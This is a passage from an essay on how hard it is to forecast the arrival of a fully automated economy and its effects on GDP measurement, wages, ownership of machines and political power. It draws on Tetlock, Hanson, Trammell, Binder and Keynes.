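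The specialists' biggest advantage was in telling countries apart, since they knew which ones had weapons programmes. That doesn't help with forecasting a machine economy, because there is only one world economy and a forecaster can only estimate when it will change. The question about nuclear war is more similar. Specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years, while the others gave it 13%, and the specialists were closer to the truth. But for the next fifty years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 29% and 30%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help to choose between them.

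Encouragingly, people could probably see a machine economy coming several years ahead if they watched for the new mines, power stations and factories it would need. Nuclear weapons programs are similar, because a country that wants a bomb has to build reactors or enrichment plants first, which can take years and is hard to hide completely.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a larger record of past forecasts and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge. A forecast from 1964, for example, said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether any machine in 2000, such as a chess computer, met that description. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and researchers usually had no simple method, such as continuing the existing trend, to compare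 the forecasts against.

One precise forecast, made in 1980, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But Muehlhauser quotes it as an example of clear wording, so it doesn't show that forecasts were usually this accurate. Population also changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

Even a clear forecast can be impossible to check. Muehlhauser mentions a forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over, for which one available source counted only those aged 15 and over. Counts of humanoid robots already differ by thousands depending on who does the counting. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI precisely, but testing directly whether AI meets that definition would require every human to die.

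### Past predictions about AI

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Four decades after his 1985 deadline, they still can't. Simon knew as much about AI as anyone at the time, so even an expert's forecast can be decades too early.

More recently, AI researchers seem to have made the opposite mistake. The date by which they gave machines even odds of doing every task was 2061 in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and 2042 in its 2024 survey, according to Portfolio. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, and nearly all of the change in the date came after 2022. If people use new information well, their revisions should be hard to predict, and some should go in each direction. Every revision since 2016 has made the date earlier, which suggests that researchers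 have been slow to update, though different people answered each time.

Forecasts for a single year have been better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters' median predictions for 2025 were about right on AI test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

Accuracy over one year doesn't show who is right about the next thirty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People with very different long-range views can expect similar AI test scores next year but disagree about whether high scores will soon lead to automated research, let alone automated mines.

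The recent run of underestimates of AI progress doesn't make the earliest dates right either, because it comes mostly from tests that AI systems take on computers. Simon's contemporaries had also just seen computers prove theorems and play draughts, but physical work turned out to be much harder for machines than either.

### Tasks or occupations

The wording of a question can change the forecast date by more than half a century, as the 2024 survey found when it asked about "every task" and "every occupation". AI Impacts asks different people each question, so no respondent has to reconcile the two dates.

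Surveying more people would measure this inconsistency more precisely but wouldn't remove it. The 2024 results already come from 1,580 people.

People may answer differently about tasks and occupations because the words bring different examples to mind. "Task" may suggest tests that AI systems keep passing, such as writing code or solving a mathematical problem. "Occupation" may suggest a nurse or a plumber, and somebody who considers every occupation will look for the hardest one to automate. If so, only the people asked about occupations are thinking about the slowest part of the problem. Researchers could check by asking the same people both questions, showing them the contradiction and letting them revise their answers.

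The format of the question may also matter, because some respondents give dates while others give probabilities for periods of up to 40 years. Tetlock and colleagues found that people raise their probabilities too little for longer periods. A constant risk that comes to 20% over five years comes to 36% over ten and 67% over twenty-five. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower figures for the longer periods than a constant risk implies. If AI researchers make the same mistake, their probabilities for 40 years would be too low, and the survey's even-odds date would be too late.

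The choice of whom to survey can shift the forecast the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field.

Summaries of surveys can add errors. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to guess what share of the panellists would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average guess was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post about the panel, the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism. The expected share of panellists who choose "rapid" is very different from the probability of rapid progress. If everybody was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would also be sure that most of the panel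 would choose something else.

### What still helps

In Tetlock's data, the average of many people's forecasts beat most of the individuals, and averaging helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. Averaging cancels random errors but not errors that everyone shares, such as those caused by slow updating in the AI surveys or by an ambiguous question.

Forecasters can give conditional forecasts instead of a single date, estimating what would follow if something else happened first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on projects that take a month. Such estimates can expose hidden disagreements. If the chance is 18% with such AI and 8% overall, the chance of getting such AI can't be more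 than about 44% (8 ÷ 18). Someone who accepts the 18% but considers such AI almost certain should therefore give an overall figure higher than 8%.

A conditional forecast is useful only if its condition is clear and might occur. If the condition never occurs, nobody can score the forecast. For example, the forecast "If robots can do every job, output will double within four years" could remain untested for a century.

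Milestones that people can check within a few years help forecast the date only if rival views predict different results. Suppose somebody considers a fast view and a slow view equally likely. If the chance that humanoid shipments will keep growing quickly until 2029 is 90% on the fast view and 70% on the slow one, seeing that growth raises the probability of the fast view only from 50% to 56%. Now suppose the milestone is robots doing most of the assembly in a robot factory by 2029, with an 80% chance on the fast view and 20% on the slow one. If that happens, the probability of the fast view rises from 50% to 80%.

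Cotra and Lee began such a list by naming the signs that would change their minds. A milestone can still be misleading if companies aim for it, for instance by building a showcase factory that runs without people but costs too much to copy.

Debate seems to help less than one might hope. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters discussed long-run threats to humanity for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's mind much. Debate may be more useful for finding milestones on which the two sides disagree than for agreeing on a date.

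Tetlock and colleagues suggest asking first whether an event will ever happen, and then by what dates it will be 25%, 50% or 75% likely to have happened, assuming it eventually does. If a forecaster gives a 15% chance that a machine economy never arrives, the overall chance that it has arrived reaches 50% only when the chance assuming it eventually arrives reaches 59%. That could be years after the median date under that assumption. The method still requires forecasters to estimate the chance that it never arrives, for which they have no data.

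A forecaster who knows this little should avoid giving very low probabilities to either an early date or a late one. The usual scoring method, the Brier score, gives little incentive to do this. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.98 and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81, only slightly better (lower is better). For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The same two forecasters would then score 4.6 and 2.3, so the penalty for giving 1% is twice the penalty for giving 10%.

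A very wide range doesn't help with many decisions. A student deciding whether to spend ten years training as a surgeon needs a narrower forecast than anyone can honestly give. But governments can start measuring automation in chip plants without one, since this costs little and would help whether the date is 2035 or 2120.

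## Why the economic and social outcomes are hard to foresee

Even if everybody knew that a machine economy would arrive in 2050, they wouldn't know whether most people in it would be rich or poor, or how much say those people would have in running it. Binder points out that the machines and materials that go into factories could just as easily go into homes or weapons. What the machines produced would depend on who owned them and what laws the owners had to obey. It would also be hard to say how rich such an economy was.

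### How GDP depends on prices

Real GDP is meant to measure how much an economy produces after removing the effect of price changes. Statisticians have to weight different products by their prices to add them up, and full automation would change those prices enormously.

In a hypothetical economy that produces only machine-made goods and hours of care by human nurses, robots raise the output of goods tenfold while the amount of care stays the same.

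| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 1,000 |
| Price of one good | $10 | $1 |
| Hours of care | 100 | 100 |
| Price of an hour of care | $10 | $50 |

Output rises 5.5-fold at the old prices, from $2,000 to $11,000, but only 18% at the new prices, from $5,100 to $6,000. Both calculations are correct. They differ because a good was worth an hour of care at the old prices, when goods were scarce, and is worth about a minute of care at the new ones.

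Computers have already made measured economic growth depend heavily on which year's prices are used. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that the American economy grew by 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Older prices give higher growth because computing power was much more expensive then, so the increase in computer output counts for more of the total.

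Since 1996 American statisticians have therefore calculated each year's growth at both that year's prices and the previous year's, and combined the two:

growth factor = √(factor at old prices × factor at new prices)

Statisticians then link the yearly results in a chain. In the example, GDP grows about 2.5-fold when calculated in a single step, but it would roughly double if prices and quantities changed steadily and statisticians linked many small steps.

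Chained GDP doesn't need a base year, but it can depend on the order of events. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing at 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows at 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%, although they are better off than they would be with food alone. If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would be lower than if nobody had ever invented them, even though people would have the same amount of food. Chained GDP is sure to avoid this problem only if everybody has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same way however rich they become. This condition doesn't hold in practice, because the poor spend a larger share of their income on food than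 the rich do.

Faster invention could therefore make people better off while slowing GDP growth, so Trammell's forecast is very wide. If machines can do everything, the middle half of his range for peak GDP growth runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. He also sees about a one in three chance that something scarce, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently holds growth to no more than about ten times today's rate.

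Binder considers physical output a better guide than GDP to military power, employment and material abundance. But a tonne of steel adds the same amount to physical output whether it goes into artillery shells or hospital beds, so the total doesn't show how well people live either.

### Would wages collapse?

In Hanson's model of machine intelligence, wages fall along with computer prices, because no employer pays a person more than a machine would cost for the same work. If those prices halve every two years, wages drop to about 3% of their starting level in ten years and could fall below what a person needs to live on. Hanson compares workers to horses, which became more useful when people built better carriages and then lost their work to cars.

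In a post on automation and wages, Trammell argues that cheap robots alone wouldn't have this effect. Robots that can do any job are like extra workers, and a larger workforce doesn't lower wages if the amount of equipment grows in proportion. He adds robots to the textbook equation:

Y = Kᵃ(L + N)¹⁻ᵃ

Here N is the number of robot workers and K is the equipment that people and robots use. Investors divide their money so that the last dollar spent on robots earns as much as the last dollar spent on equipment. This gives

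equipment per worker = a/(1 − a) × cost of a robot worker

If a is one third, each worker, human or robot, ends up with equipment worth half the cost of a robot, and wages vary with the cube root of that amount. Binder's total of $34 trillion for American capital is roughly $200,000 per worker today. The table shows what would happen once investors had built as many robots as they wanted.

| Cost of a robot that replaces one worker | Equipment per worker | Wages compared with today |
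|---|---|---|
| $11,000 | $5,500 | 30% |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | 63% |
| $400,000 | $200,000 | 100% |
| $1 million | $500,000 | 136% |

The first row follows from Binder's estimates for robot bodies and computing. Hanson is right that wages would fall at that cost, but they would then stay at 30% unless robot prices kept falling faster than the prices of other equipment. The exact figure means little, because nobody could run a steel mill with $5,500 of equipment per worker. But the table shows that wages depend on what robots cost compared with everything else workers use.

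Trammell also describes two ways wages could fall further. First, if land and minerals ran short, each additional worker or robot would have less to work with. Second, owners might stop buying tools that help people and put nearly all their money into machines that work without them.

Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers at the start of a build-out, so more people might work in factories than before. Rising wages in those first few years would be weak evidence that wages would stay high.

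### Work that people want from people

Hanson allows for one exception to falling wages. Customers might value being served by a real person, perhaps as a mark of status, and machines could not then undercut the price. In his calculation, labour's share of output falls from 25% to 5% and stays there, while output grows by 31% a year and population by 1.5%. Wages would start at a fifth of today's level, recover in about five and a half years and be nearly four times today's level after ten. Without this demand for human service, they would by then be at 3% of today's level, so a fairly mild preference changes the result more than a hundredfold.

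Jobs protected by this preference differ from jobs that firms could automate but haven't. Restrepo expects some jobs of the second kind to remain, but their pay can't stay above the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. That limit goes away only if customers refuse a machine at any price.

This prediction could fail because it requires customers to keep spending the same share of a rapidly growing income on human service. Today's customers have never had to choose between a nurse and an equally good machine at a hundredth of the price. Children who grow up with machine teachers may not care whether a person teaches their own children. The customers would also need money. If a few thousand families owned all the machines, billions of people would compete to serve them, and the workers' pay would depend on how much service those families wanted to buy.

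### Who owns the machines?

Low wages wouldn't make people poor if they owned enough machines. Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, a summary of a conversation with Hanson, describes his view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". People would keep getting richer, as the economist Julian Simon expected, because they owned land, capital and robots. The robots would earn barely enough to keep running, much as Thomas Malthus had predicted for human workers.

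*Paradox of Abundance* (2015) points out that most citizens of market economies earn their income mainly from their own scarce labour. If machines made labour abundant, people would be richer on average, but those without capital could struggle to make a living.

Governments could spread ownership by giving a public fund a share of the machines. Suppose the fund starts with 5% and reinvests at the same rate as private owners. After ten doublings, its yearly income would be about 51 times the economy's total yearly output today. If it then paid out only a fifth of that income, the public would still receive about ten times today's output every year. But if the fund paid out everything it earned from the start, while private owners still doubled their machines ten times, its share would shrink from 5% to about 0.005%, and its yearly payout would still be only 5% of today's output. The rule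 for reinvestment would matter at least as much as the size of the original share.

A government could also tax the robots' owners. Trammell thinks that full automation might even reduce inequality, because it would remove one of the main reasons to tolerate it, which is that high taxes can discourage productive people from working. High taxes could still lead owners to build their next factory in another country, or to spend their profits instead of reinvesting them.

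More seriously, the people who would lose from sharing might be able to block it. A reader of Trammell's post worried that as more income went to capital, political power would concentrate among a few owners, who could then weaken the welfare state. National funds and taxes would also do nothing for people in countries that owned few machines, unless richer countries chose to share.

### Governments that don't need their citizens

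Binder is more pessimistic about political power. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he argues that this has helped to keep rulers accountable. A government that got its income from automated factories and fought with drones would need few of either. Rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their people, and often do. Binder again makes the comparison with horses, which engines replaced in the cavalry as well as in the fields.

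He expects a similar change between countries. A small country with automated industry could have far more firepower than a populous one without it. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage at this stage, and could win the industrial race even after losing the race to develop the best AI. A reader replied that AI planners could do the calculations that markets now do, but would find it harder to learn what individual people want. That would be much less of a handicap for a government that mainly wanted weapons than for one trying to please consumers.

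There is a good case against the prediction that people will lose political power once machines do their work. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still answers to voters despite its oil revenue. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work and don't fight in wars, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. Unlike the horses that engines replaced, people would enter a machine economy with property, rights and organisations, which they could use to protect one another.

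But Norway and the pensioners test only part of Binder's argument. Every government that pays pensions, including Norway's, still relies on human workers, police and soldiers. If an elected leader tried to cancel an election today, many officials and soldiers would have to cooperate, and some might refuse. A leader who commanded loyal machines would need much less cooperation. No country has been in that position, so there is no historical evidence of how well a country's institutions would hold up.

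### Data from a world of workers

Economists' estimates of how people save, spend and work come from societies in which most adults depend on wages, and they might not hold if those wages disappeared. The economist Robert Lucas similarly argued in the 1970s that people change their behaviour when economic policy changes, so patterns measured under the old policy may no longer hold.

Saving, for example, is hard to predict. In Binder's saving formula, raising η (how quickly extra consumption loses its value) from 1.5 to 3 would lengthen the doubling time from about two years to four. We can't tell from today's data which value would apply, because people now save for retirement or in case they lose their jobs, and neither motive would make much sense for someone who had never had a job. The biggest savers might also be governments or companies.

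Incomes could also rise far beyond the range anyone has studied. Growth of 30% a year for 25 years would multiply output by about 700. Trammell says he has no idea whether people that rich would want more of the same things or a greater variety, and his growth forecast depends on the answer.

Research on unemployment has a similar limitation. People who lose their jobs today are often unhappy, but they also lose income and status, and most of the people around them still work. It is hard to know how much of the unhappiness would remain if everybody had a good income and nobody was expected to have a job.

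### Keynes's 15-hour week

John Maynard Keynes tried to forecast life a century ahead in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times as high by 2030. People's basic needs would be largely met, and a 15-hour week would be enough for those who still wanted to work. He assumed no important wars or important increase in population.

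Keynes was right about growth, even though the Second World War began nine years after his forecast. British output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level (Crafts 2021, *The 15-Hour Week*). But he looks badly wrong about leisure, because the average working week fell only from about 48 hours to 35, much less than he expected.

Keynes's prediction about working hours looks much better when measured over a whole lifetime. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old British man in 1931 could expect to spend 38.5% of his remaining waking hours in paid work. By 2011 this had fallen to 22.8%. Averaged over every week of adult life, including retirement, expected paid work fell from 43 hours to about 26. Avenir Suisse's *The Figure* gives a similar comparison, with more than 40 hours a week for somebody born in 1930 and about 20 for a university student today.

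Most of the extra free time came after retirement, because people live longer and stop working earlier. Crafts estimates that the expected length of retirement grew by almost twelve years. This helps explain why the working week stayed long, since people had to save for a longer retirement.

Keynes missed other social changes too. The share of British married women with jobs rose from 10% in 1931 to 49% in 1971, and men took on more of the housework. He called the idle rich an "advance guard" showing everybody else what a life of leisure would be like, but by the 2010s highly educated British men were doing slightly more paid work each day than men with little education. He also paid little attention to how productivity gains would be divided. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that most of the gains since the 1980s have gone to the well-off.

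Keynes was good at predicting compound growth and bad at predicting how people would use and share the results. One forecast can't establish a general rule, but predictions about a machine economy have the same two parts. Growth depends partly on things engineers can measure, such as how much machinery a steel mill needs. How people use and share the output depends partly on what voters in 2070 will want, which nobody can measure.

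Warnings of mass unemployment have a worse record. Hanson (2015), in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, recalls waves of alarm in the 1960s and 1980s, and criticises a 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. The estimate came mainly from researchers' judgements about 70 kinds of job, with almost no explanation. Hanson bet $1,200, at 12 to 1, that labour's share of American income wouldn't fall below 40% by 2025, and it didn't. But in all these cases, people who lost their jobs could move to work that machines couldn't do. Despite the earlier false alarms, Hanson expects robots to take nearly all jobs eventually.

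### What politics would decide

Most economic models of full automation predict faster growth and a smaller share of income for labour, provided no essential work still needs people. Their predictions for wages differ. Trammell and Korinek point out that wages could fall, but could also rise, because a small share of an enormous output can still be a good wage.

The models can't determine who receives the rest of the income. At the same growth rate, that income could give everybody a comfortable life or pay for an arms race, depending on ownership, taxes, voting rights and relations between countries. Binder thinks everyone could have the living standard of a wealthy American within about ten years of full automation, and that the main obstacles would be "political rather than physical".

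If he is right that governments listen to citizens partly because they need them, citizens will have the most influence before machines replace them. Workers who can still strike and soldiers who can still refuse orders are in a better position to demand a public fund or legal limits on armed robots than their grandchildren might be. A later government could repeal such laws, but it would have to take away something people already had.
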